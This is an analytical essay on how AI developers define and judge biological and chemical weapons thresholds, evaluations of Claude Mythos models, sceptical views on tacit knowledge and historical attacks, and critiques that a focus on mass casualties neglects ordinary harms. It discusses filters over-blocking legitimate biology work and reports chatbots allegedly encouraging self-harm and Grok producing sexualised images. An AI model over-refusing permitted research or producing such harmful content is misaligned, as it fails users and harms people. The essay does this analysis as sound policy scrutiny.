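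That attacker could be a state laboratory, which might gain nothing from help with routine work but lack one of those few hundred specialists. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's Biology Safeguards* cites the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, which concluded that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* makes a similar division. A model is "High" if it gives novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI compares this help with the tools available in 2021. A model is "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, connected to the right equipment, it could engineer or synthesise a regulated or new biological threat from start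 to finish without a person involved. The framework is meant to prevent severe harm, which for OpenAI means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Under the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model reaches the level for CBRN weapons if it gives attackers with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. This is the only one of these definitions based on expected harm, which in principle depends on the number of attackers and their chances of success as well as how much help each one gets.

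OpenAI and Anthropic fix their baselines in 2021 and 2023, so the baselines don't rise with every release. But the important words in these definitions, such as "significantly", "meaningful" and "severe", mostly have no numbers attached, so two careful analysts could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold.

### Three judgements about new weapons

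Anthropic has not tried very hard to settle whether its recent models are past CB-1, and instead applies the ASL-3 protections as if they were. In April, it described Claude Mythos Preview in a *System Card* (2026), the report a company publishes with a new model. An unofficial summary, hugobowne's *Section 2*, reports that the model had probably crossed CB-1. The harder question in 2026 has been whether models are past CB-2.

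Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview fell short of the CB-2 threshold. At that time, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, make weapons capable of far more damage than COVID-19. On 26 May Anthropic replaced this wording with the current test of whether a model can substitute for scarce experts. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its log of policy changes that the aim was "to better track the threat model of concern".

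Under the revision, harm on the scale of COVID-19 now counts, where before it had to be far greater. But the model must also replace a kind of expert that hardly anyone can hire, so significant help is no longer enough.

Two weeks later Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which is the same model with stronger safeguards for general use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) concludes that the model did not cross CB-2, but calls this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". The company thought Mythos 5 was near the threshold, could already stand in for world-class experts in a few areas, and without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That sounds much like the help described in the old threshold, though it doesn't settle whether Mythos 5 would have met the old standard for harm. Anthropic has not said in its log whether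 early results from the model influenced the new wording.

The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from an exercise in defending crops against an engineered disease. Biologists were paired with experts in using AI, and each pair worked on a plan with the model's help. Pairs with generalist biologists did better overall than those with specialists in plant disease, and graders thought that the two days' work would have taken months without the model. The evidence against CB-2 was that the model rarely produced new ideas that impressed reviewers and had poor strategic judgement, as it would identify a flaw in a plan and carry the plan out anyway.

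Anthropic added that it could not check in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work, and listed this with the weaknesses that counted against CB-2. On a strictly precautionary view, it should instead count in favor of treating the model as if it had reached CB-2, because untested designs don't rule that out, even though they are not evidence for it.

Claude Mythos 5.1 followed in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model again concludes that it fell short, this time "with some uncertainty". The model's gains over Mythos 5 were modest. Generalists no longer beat specialists in the crop exercise, though graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart. Reviewers also found faults that would matter to a weapons team, such as misreported findings from the scientific literature and laboratory plans that ignored limits on space and staff.

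The reviewers mostly used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards removed, because the normal version refuses many of the relevant requests. Anthropic suspected that the weaknesses were somewhat worse in that version than in the one it released, and said this modestly reduced its confidence. Those weaknesses were the main grounds for ruling CB-2 out, so a test version that exaggerated them would make the released model look safer than it is.

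Anthropic also reports that biology reviewers who had tried both models rated Mythos 5.1 no higher than Mythos 5. No expert in its tests had yet rated any model's help as equal to a world-leading specialist's.

The answer was the same for all three models, but confidence in it dropped with Mythos 5. Anthropic described its next model as only modestly better.

### What a crossing would have changed

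Without waiting for a model to cross the CB-2 threshold, Anthropic released Fable 5 with new classifiers that restrict advanced biological research, and it kept the same protections for Fable 5.1. This is much of what the company plans to do for a model that does cross the threshold, which is to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses. It also plans to identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to them.

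The gap is larger in security. For models past CB-2, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt roughly the level RAND calls SL4, which is meant to withstand most operations by leading state hackers. The company does not promise to meet that level alone, and it kept its existing ASL-3 security for Mythos 5. It acknowledged that a determined and sophisticated state would have a significant chance of gaining access to the model without its safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. Filtering a chatbot's answers would not protect against this kind of access.

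If Anthropic had applied its 2025 rule to CB-2, Mythos 5 would have needed the next level of protection because it was too close to the threshold. Anthropic has since moved away from that rule, and its current policy relies more on an overall argument about risk and less on sorting models into those it can and cannot rule out. In practice, it now presumes that its models have crossed the lower threshold, but requires much stronger evidence before saying that one has crossed the higher. An analyst who reads "did not cross CB-2" as "we have ruled this out" will therefore be overconfident.

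### Outside review and earlier warnings

Outside reviewers of the published evidence on Mythos 5.1 agreed that the model had probably not crossed CB-2, but they were less satisfied with how Anthropic had reached that conclusion. The decision relied heavily on the opinions of possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom had rated the model's help with chemical weapons. The reviewers also suspected that an automated test of RNA sequence design understated the model's ability, because they estimated that the people it was compared with had received two to ten times its resources.

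The reviewers' main complaint was that nobody outside the company appeared to have assessed its conclusion. Outside firms had helped run and grade some of the biology tests, but that is a smaller job than deciding what all the tests show together. The evaluation group METR had examined a different risk, automated AI research. The reviewers wanted a third party to see the unpublished data and publish its own view, as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio had done for one of Anthropic's broader risk reports.

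A separate proposal addresses how the thresholds are built. To conclude that a model has crossed CB-2, a company needs evidence about a whole chain of work that nobody can ethically test from start to finish, whereas one weak step is enough to conclude that it hasn't. Honest evaluators will therefore tend to find that a model hasn't crossed the threshold, even as evidence of danger accumulates.

A single weakness in a model can be a good reason to rule out danger, but only if the attacker can't supply the missing skill. The team described in CB-2 includes people with recent doctorates, who could catch some of the errors that would defeat a novice. They would be less able to supply the originality and judgement of a world-leading specialist, so a model's weaknesses in those two areas deserve the most weight.

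The proposal would keep CB-1 and CB-2 but add warning levels between them, each tied to progress on a particular bottleneck. The triggers would be measurable, such as how much faster a team finishes a task with the model or how often a person has to correct the model. The company would commit to the thresholds before seeing the results. Once a model met a trigger, the company would have to justify *not* adding protections.

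A trigger based on time saved would almost certainly have fired for Mythos 5, because graders thought two days of work had replaced months. The outcome might have been much the same, since Anthropic added classifiers anyway, but outsiders could have checked the decision against what Anthropic had promised. Google DeepMind already uses a version of this idea, setting alert thresholds on its tests below the critical level to leave time to prepare before a model reaches it.

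Warning levels would still require judgement, because someone has to choose the bottlenecks and the numbers, which the proposal leaves to people with more expertise in biology. A company could also set its triggers too high, or train models that do well at everything except the measured tasks. I still expect warning levels to be an improvement, because under the present system companies make no specific promises covering their most difficult decisions.

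### Companies as their own judges

The company that decides whether a model is too dangerous to release normally also earns money by releasing it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company. Anthropic's current policy requires outside review of a risk report only when a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the report's public version leaves out important information, so crossing CB-2 would not be enough to require it.

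The company can also change the rules. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The 2026 rewrite separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, expected the retreat from "hard commitments" to upset some people, but pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise its policy.

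Anthropic's reason for the change is competition. If one careful developer stops while the others continue, the least careful ones determine how fast the technology advances, and the world may be no safer. This is a serious argument, but any company could use it to excuse almost any release. Anthropic's policy partly guards against this by requiring both the board and the trust to approve the risk report when a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.

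The trust can also demand an outside review, at least 200 employees see the full risk reports, and staff can report violations anonymously. Anthropic publishes much evidence against its own conclusions, and without it the outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1 would have had little to criticise. The company is still not a disinterested judge, and it does not really claim to be. It recommends that third parties eventually decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough.

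A company that judges its own models has less reason to find out whether safeguards are necessary once it has added them. Anthropic says it may spend less effort determining whether a model has crossed a threshold when the matching safeguards are already in place. That is a sensible use of a safety team's time, but it leaves governments with a growing number of models that companies treat as dangerous and few firm findings that they are.

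### Blocked biology

Broad filters also stop people from doing legitimate work. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. In its apps, blocked questions went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so most users got a weaker answer instead of none. Even so, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of questions triggered the switch to the older model.

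Some over-blocking is unavoidable because dangerous requests are so rare. If ten out of a million daily biology questions came from someone planning an attack, a filter that caught nine of them and wrongly blocked only 1% of the rest would stop about 10,000 legitimate questions a day. A stricter filter might catch the tenth, but it would also block thousands more legitimate questions. Some of the people blocked would be working on vaccines and outbreak detection, so over-blocking can reduce safety somewhat as well as inconvenience users.

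Anthropic replies that a sophisticated attacker can make a dangerous task look like ordinary research, so a filter that blocks only obviously sinister questions would miss the people CB-2 is about. The company also argues that blocking biology allowed it to release the model for everything else. It chose wide coverage over precision to launch sooner, and said it would make the filters more accurate afterwards.

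Vetted access is the more promising answer. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program lets approved individuals and organisations use Mythos 5.1 with fewer restrictions on biology. This works best for established institutions, which can easily show who they are and what they do. A student or a small laboratory without well-known partners may find this harder to show, although their questions can be just as legitimate. Vetting also cannot exclude a trained scientist with a respectable employer and bad intentions, who could use what the model provides better than a novice could.

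## The view that skill, materials and intent remain the real barriers

Sceptics think that very few people have both a scientist's skill and a wish to kill thousands, and that chatbots will not create many more of them. Someone who wants to start an epidemic needs practical laboratory skill, a dangerous organism, somewhere to work and a reason to prefer disease to a gun or a bomb. A lack of facts seldom stopped would-be attackers, so on this view a chatbot that supplies facts changes little.

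The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons*, sponsored by the US State Department, makes this case. It starts from the historical record, in which biological attacks are extremely rare and deliberately spread disease has never had a major effect on a conflict. Attackers outside governments have used basic methods. In 1984, for example, a cult contaminated salad bars in Oregon with salmonella, making about 750 people ill but killing nobody. The article argues that if these weapons were simple to make, more states and terrorist groups would have been satisfied with their results.

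According to the commentary, biological weapons are hard to develop because they use living organisms. Nuclear material behaves predictably, but organisms evolve and react to how people handle them, so a developer faces a long period of trial and error at every stage. In this view, the skill needed to handle a pathogen is a greater barrier than getting one.

Sceptics also discount alarming demonstrations. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked students without scientific training to see what chatbots could tell them about causing a pandemic. Within an hour the students had the names of four candidate viruses and an outline of how someone might obtain them. The story reached the most senior policymakers, but the students had made nothing, and nobody had checked how far a similar group would have got with a search engine.

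Some of the sceptics' evidence is out of date. The commentary cites UK intelligence experts who in July 2023 compared AI to an extremely junior analyst. That description hardly fits Claude Mythos 5's work in Anthropic's crop-disease exercise.

### Tacit knowledge

The argument from skill rests on tacit knowledge. Michael Polanyi, the chemist and philosopher who developed the idea in the 1950s and 1960s, wrote that "we can know more than we can tell." An experienced laboratory worker may see that a culture looks wrong well before they can explain why. Written methods leave such things out, often because the writer doesn't realise they matter, so a reader who follows every line can still fail. The usual remedy is to work beside someone who has the skill.

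Kathleen Vogel, who studies science and security, applied this to weapons in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013). One case is the team in New York State that re-created poliovirus in 2002 from its published genetic sequence. Vogel interviewed the scientists and found that they relied on one delicate preparation, which members of the laboratory learned from each other and which sometimes failed even for them. The published paper gave little idea of this, and many commentators took the experiment as proof that anyone with the sequence could now make the virus. Vogel concluded that analysts who track only the technology will overestimate how quickly a dangerous ability spreads.

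Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), which draws on interviews with former Soviet and American weapons scientists, argues that how a weapons programme is organised also matters. Much of the programme's knowledge belongs to teams, and it disappears when managers break up the teams or stop people from talking to each other. Secrecy makes this worse because a covert programme has to keep its staff apart, even though they need to share what they know to solve technical problems.

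Both books predate chatbots, which a conspirator can consult without telling anyone else about the plot. Chatbots weaken the books' argument about secrecy more than their argument about hands-on skill.

### The Soviet programme, Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

The Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. It expanded the programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons, and employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites. In 1979 an accidental release of anthrax from a military site in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. The weapons were real, but sceptics point to the effort and resources they required. Ouagrham-Gormley describes how a new plant in Kazakhstan received written procedures for an existing anthrax weapon and still needed experienced staff from elsewhere and years of further work. Soviet scientists stressed "how complicated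 it is to produce a new strain".

But the programme's size is a poor guide to what a terrorist would need. Soviet planners wanted an arsenal for a world war, with weapons that would survive storage and could be delivered by missile, whereas a small group could do terrible harm with much less.

Sceptics most often cite Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult. It had large sums of money, its own premises and members with scientific training, including a biologist who had done graduate work in virology. In the first half of the 1990s it tried repeatedly to attack people with botulinum toxin and anthrax, but as far as anyone knows it killed nobody with either. Later tests showed that its anthrax was a nearly harmless strain used in animal vaccines. The cult did far more harm with chemical weapons. Its 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands.

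Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned cult members for *Aum Shinrikyo*, a 2011 CNAS study. They found that the cult's hierarchy helped it start and fund the weapons work but distorted how members carried it out and judged the results. The cult's money and its members' degrees did not make up for that. People who worry about AI can reply that Aum failed partly because of mistakes that another group might not repeat.

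The anthrax letters of 2001, however, suggest that one person can be enough to carry out a deadly biological attack. The letters killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a senior microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, had sent them alone. Ivins died by suicide in 2008 before any trial, and a National Research Council panel found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker had decades of practice and worked with the material every day. Sceptics can fairly say that this shows how much skill and access matter, but it also shows that intent may be the only barrier left for someone already inside a laboratory.

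### What *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* found

By late 2024, there was a small body of research on whether chatbots helped people plan biological attacks. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues reviewed it in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) and concluded that it didn't justify the concern.

They found four studies of chatbots and attack planning. The MIT exercise had about a dozen participants and did not compare chatbots with the internet. RAND's study had 45 participants and OpenAI's had 100, half of them with biology doctorates, and neither found a statistically significant gain from AI. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model but did not say how many people took part or whether the result was significant. One contractor, Gryphon Scientific, had worked on three of the four studies.

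The team also criticised all four studies for covering only information and planning. An attacker must also make the agent and release it, and the team knew of no experiment linking better information to success at those steps. It cited estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. It was equally doubtful about specialised biological design tools, which at that time needed skilled users and lacked enough good data.

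These criticisms were fair, but they are better evidence that nobody has shown much danger than that little danger exists. Small trials can easily miss real effects. If AI doubled the share of people who succeed at a task, from 10% with the internet to 20% with AI, a trial with 50 people in each group would still fail to find a statistically significant difference about 70% of the time.

In the first version, Peppin and colleagues also quoted OpenAI's judgement that its o1 models did not enable non-experts to create biological threats, because that takes "hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace". They dropped that passage from the version they published in June 2025. They reported instead that OpenAI's newer "deep research" system could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat, and that Anthropic thought Claude 3.7 Sonnet was starting to match or beat people on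 several biology tests. They still concluded that harm from AI in biology was a future risk and not an immediate one, but said it would be irresponsible to dismiss the risk outright. A month later OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent as if it could help novices, so sceptics could no longer cite the company's confidence to support their view.

Several of the authors worked for Cohere or Mistral AI, which develop models and would have to pay for stricter biological testing. That is a reason to read their claims carefully, as it is with Anthropic's judgements of its own models. But the authors' main points about missing comparisons and steps are easy to verify.

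Cautious commentators in 2026 have tended to argue less about what AI can't do. The virologist Jason Kaelber considers the danger real but not a threat to civilisation, and thinks much of the safety debate has the wrong targets, according to the episode notes for Nicole Wiley's interview with Kaelber, *The Real Risk of AI-Designed Viruses* (2026). In the Milken Institute's *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director* (2026), Michael Kratsios, who directs that office, described the cyber risk as already here and the biological danger as still to come. He said future models "may be really good at things related to biological threats" and that the government therefore needed to be able to test for them. This view leaves room for scepticism about today's models but still requires taking future ones seriously.

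### RAND's reply on tacit knowledge

The most direct criticism of the sceptics came from RAND, whose earlier trial the sceptics had relied on. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments underestimate the danger because they wrongly assume that making a biological weapon depends on skills nobody can put into words.

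They offer two kinds of evidence. One is people who managed difficult technical work without formal training, such as the Norwegian extremist who built a large bomb alone in 2011 and killed eight people with it in Oslo. The other is tests of the models themselves. Brent and McKelvey listed the elements a project of this kind needs to succeed and checked whether a chatbot could describe each one accurately. They concluded that three models from 2024 could guide a user through re-creating poliovirus.

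Vogel had studied the same virus, and the two seemingly opposite conclusions can be reconciled. Vogel showed that one laboratory had relied on knowledge it never wrote down, and Brent and McKelvey argue that somebody could write it down. A model trained on thousands of papers, manuals and forum posts may well contain a tip that the original team left out of its article.

The sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds: knowledge that is unwritten only because nobody bothered to record it or somebody wanted to keep it secret, bodily skill such as riding a bicycle, and knowledge that exists only in a group that works together. Brent and McKelvey are convincing about the first kind but less so about bodily skill, because an accurate description of a movement does not make a beginner good at it. The Norwegian case supports them only a little, since explosives, unlike living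 organisms, don't mutate or die when a beginner handles them badly.

Settling the question requires watching novices try to follow AI guidance. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, AI made no real difference to whether novices completed the core tasks, which favours the sceptics, at least for models from mid-2025. Brent and McKelvey judged guidance by its accuracy, which is a much easier standard to meet than whether a novice succeeded with it.

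### Photographs, robots and contractors

A photograph can partly make up for a beginner's poor description of a problem. The Virology Capabilities Test, which Jasper Götting and colleagues published in 2025, measures the ability to diagnose problems in virus experiments, and many of its questions include images. Expert virologists with internet access scored about 22% on questions chosen to suit their specialties, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%. So a model has at least some ability to look at a failed experiment and suggest a cause, which sceptics had counted as tacit knowledge. But the test provides a well-chosen picture and the relevant background, while a novice has to know what to photograph and then carry out the repair.

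AI is also getting better at using the specialised tools that Peppin and colleagues thought only experts could handle. Lee, Worland and colleagues tested seven AI agents in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (2026) and found that the agents could take the first steps in using such tools, which could lower the expertise a person needs. The researchers recommend further tests of whether agents can design anything with the tools. The shortage of data is also less reassuring now. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a research review, leaving harmful data out of a model's training isn't enough to stop people from adding the ability later.

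Automation may eventually replace some hands-on laboratory skill as well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI agents can already operate laboratory equipment. In an autonomous laboratory, an AI system plans experiments, robots carry them out and the system analyses the results. A person without bench skills could in principle use one, or pay a contract laboratory to do part of the work. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a test of hazardous knowledge in AI models, cites automation and outsourcing as reasons to doubt that materials and equipment will remain a bottleneck.

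For now, attackers who use automated laboratories or contractors instead of doing the work themselves would face other people's supervision. The autonomous laboratories in the 2026 review work under human oversight, and contractors have staff who may ask what an order is for. Peppin and colleagues found no public experiments on whether an attacker could misdirect an automated laboratory. The skill barrier could therefore fall a long way and supervision could still stop an attacker, but only as long as laboratory owners and contractors pay attention.

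### Why rarity is a weak guide

Biological attacks may be rare because hardly anyone wants to carry one out, in which case easier methods will change little, or because some people want to but can't, in which case easier methods could change a great deal. Analysts can't tell which explanation is right by counting attacks, because people who considered one and gave up usually leave no trace.

CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* favours the second explanation, that the United States has been safe largely because weapons of mass destruction are expensive and complicated. On this view, AI could put them within reach of "evil morons" as well as evil geniuses.

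Suppose each of the estimated 30,000 capable people had a one-in-a-million chance each year of trying to start an epidemic. There would be an attempt about once every 33 years, and the record would look much as it does now. If AI and automation raised the number of capable people to three million and the chance stayed the same, there would be about three attempts a year. The one-in-a-million figure is invented, but attempts would rise a hundredfold at any fixed rate, and nobody could have predicted that rise from the quiet decades before it.

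The rate might also change. Virologists train for many years, observed by teachers and colleagues, and few people driven by rage or a passing obsession finish. If AI shortened the training, it would also weaken this screening, and the newly capable people could be more dangerous on average than those who were already capable.

Intent still explains part of the record. Nathan Paxton of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation, points out in NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* (September 2026) that biological weapons are slow and unpredictable compared with other weapons. States want them, if at all, for larger purposes such as security or prestige, and a better chatbot doesn't change those purposes. Paxton worries that the AI race might change them. If China saw American superiority in AI as a threat, it could also revise its view of American intentions about biological weapons, and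 each side's defensive steps would then alarm the other. AI could weaken intent as a barrier in this way even if it gave no one useful laboratory advice.

### Which sceptical claims survive

Of the sceptics' claims, the one that chatbots merely repeat what is on the internet has held up least well. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) cites controlled trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote significantly stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons when they could use a leading AI model. But the participants produced only plans, so the sceptics' warning against confusing a plan with a weapon still holds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that models match or beat experts on many tests of relevant knowledge, but that their effect on real-world risk remains very uncertain, partly because of the material barriers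 to production.

Skill is still a barrier, but a weaker one. There is no longer much reason to think that laboratory know-how can't be put into words, but there is good reason to think that beginners need long practice even with excellent advice. Materials also remain a barrier, as long as people keep guarding them. Lack of intent is still the best explanation for why the thousands of people who already have the skills don't use them to cause harm, but it offers no protection against the few who have decided to do so.

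That makes Aum Shinrikyo a less reassuring example than it once was. The cult had the intent, money and buildings but lacked sound technical judgement, which AI companies are now trying to sell. Its leader ignored his own scientists and might have ignored a chatbot too, but it would be unsafe to assume so.

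## The view that a line at mass casualties leaves out too much

Sceptics and their opponents disagree about how likely a mass-casualty attack is, but both treat it as the main concern. Critics of drawing the line at mass casualties think this is the wrong place to start. No AI-assisted pathogen is known to have killed anyone, while chatbots, image generators and cloned voices already hurt people every day. The critics argue that if analysts sort AI's harms into catastrophic ones and the rest, most of the money and attention will go to events that may never happen. The term "harmful output" doesn't help, because it puts an insulting post in the same category as a death.

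### Three kinds of ordinary harm

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so that is roughly 1.2 million people a week. Most would presumably have been in distress anyway, and the chatbot may have helped some of them. The figure is the number of people at risk of getting a bad answer, whether or not they got one.

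The claims of actual harm come mainly from lawsuits, and the chatbot's part in the deaths they describe is still mostly an allegation. Alice Carrier's mother blames ChatGPT's design for her daughter's suicide, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. A man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). In October 2026 the claimants' lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. The parents of Bowen Wan allege that ChatGPT helped their daughter stop taking her epilepsy medicine before she died. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) points out that no court has tested this claim.

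The cause of the harm is much harder to dispute with sexual deepfakes, because making and sharing the picture is itself the harm. Around New Year 2026, X users had Grok undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group did not check how many showed real people who had not consented, so the number of victims is unknown.

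AI also helps with ordinary crime. The FBI's internet crime centre received more than 22,000 complaints involving AI in 2025, with reported losses of about $893 million. That total could easily be too low, since it depends on victims noticing that AI was involved. The Las Vegas bombing is a weak example of AI helping with violence, since ChatGPT seems to have added little. A more troubling case is the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where the attacker killed eight people. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account in June 2025 over conversations about violence, but had decided that the threat was not imminent enough to report to the police. It is still unsettled whether ChatGPT made the attack any easier.

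Critics can use the analysts' own arithmetic to argue that suicides linked to chatbots deserve similar concern. A 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people means an average of 100 deaths a year. More than 700,000 people worldwide die by suicide annually. If chatbots were the deciding factor in one in 5,000 of those deaths, they would account for about 140 a year, more than the attack. Nobody knows the true share, and chatbots may also prevent some suicides. But anyone who accepts a rough guess about the chance of an attack can't dismiss this comparison just because it also relies on a guess.

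### How two governments narrowed their institutes

Critics' fears about attention seemed to come true in 2025, when the UK and the US both renamed their AI safety institutes and redefined their work.

The UK founded its institute in 2023, and Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said it would explore risks "from social harms like bias and misinformation, through to the most extreme risks", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. It would study how people could use AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, but would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

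The institute's new remit covered crime and security but not bias or speech, so it remained broader than mass casualties. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office on problems such as AI-made images of child abuse.

Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Ten days later, in the ministerial statement *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025), Kyle added that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, including through the Fairness Innovation Challenge programme. These statements are hard to reconcile with Sunak's description, though both accounts could be partly right if ministers had promised a wide remit and the staff had mostly worked on a narrower one.

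Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, welcomed action on criminal misuse but was "deeply concerned" that the AI Security Institute's focus would no longer include bias. The journalist Mark Say reports in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* that Birtwistle considered the narrower focus "out of step with what the public wants and expects". Kyle (2025) wrote in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the change brought the AI Security Institute into line with public expectations, but neither Kyle nor Birtwistle cited a survey.

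Other critics had different complaints. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, warned that work done in the name of security could give military AI systems superficial approval before they were ready. Ayesha Bhatti, in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, thought the government should have helped people use AI instead of concentrating on narrow risks.

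The US change came on 3 June 2025, when Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lutnick complained that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The centre would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. It would also look for hidden malicious behaviour and foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems. So the department still counted one kind of influence as a security risk, but only in AI systems from rival countries.

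Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) complain in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* that a focus on security is measurable "but potentially narrow". They analysed 10,068 public comments on the government's AI plans and found that close to 94% of civil society respondents focused on the public interest, responsible AI and safety. However, people who answer a government consultation are not a representative sample of the public, and concerns about safety can include biological weapons as well as bias.

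MacKenzie reports in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, defended the change as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carson's remaining worry was whether the centre would have enough money and authority.

That worry was justified. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). By November the centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget of $10 million a year is about one-eighth of the UK institute's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).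 A narrow remit makes sense if it lets an agency do the remaining work well, but it isn't obvious that the American centre's work has improved.

### The case for likelier threats

Some national security specialists agree that their field should concentrate on weapons and hostile actors but think it considers too few of either. In their TIME article *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) criticise a fixation on the "lone wolf virus terrorist". They want more attention paid to states and organised groups, and to chemical weapons, improvised explosives and biological agents that do not spread from person to person.

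They argue on technical grounds that a test for one weapon is a poor substitute for a test for another. Making a nerve agent takes different steps from growing a virus, so a model that is useless for one could still help with the other. Some companies publish pandemic test results without saying how the same models do on chemical or explosive attacks. The outside review of Claude Mythos 5.1 supports this complaint, since only three experts had rated that model's help with chemical weapons.

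Hersman and Nelson also argue that a chemical or bomb plot planned with AI could be a rehearsal for a later biological one. A system that reacts only to signs of an apocalypse would miss the earlier plot. This is plausible but speculative, and their case doesn't need it, because a chemical plot deserves attention for the people it could kill, whether or not it leads to anything else. Aum Shinrikyo tried both biological and chemical weapons, and its chemical weapons killed more people.

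Companies can't easily correct the imbalance alone. They see suspicious conversations, such as those of the scientists Anthropic reported in September 2026, but lack classified intelligence about who is trying to build what. Governments have that intelligence but don't see the conversations, so Hersman and Nelson propose partnerships in which people with clearance can see both.

Official testing has the same gap. The US centre's agreements with AI companies cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but are only assumed to cover terrorist misuse, according to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. As a result, there may be no tests of whether a chatbot would help a group plan a shooting or recruit followers.

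Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a devastating AI-enabled cyberattack as arguably the most pressing threat today, and cites the financial system as one area of concern. An attack on banks could do enormous damage without directly killing anyone, so a line drawn strictly at deaths would exclude it. This is one reason OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, which already meets part of the critics' objection.

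However, it is not obvious that senior practitioners are neglecting the more familiar dangers. In a survey described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, national security professionals ranked hostile misuse of AI, such as making biological or cyber weapons, as the most important AI threat to US security. That category is so broad that both sides can cite the result in support of their view.

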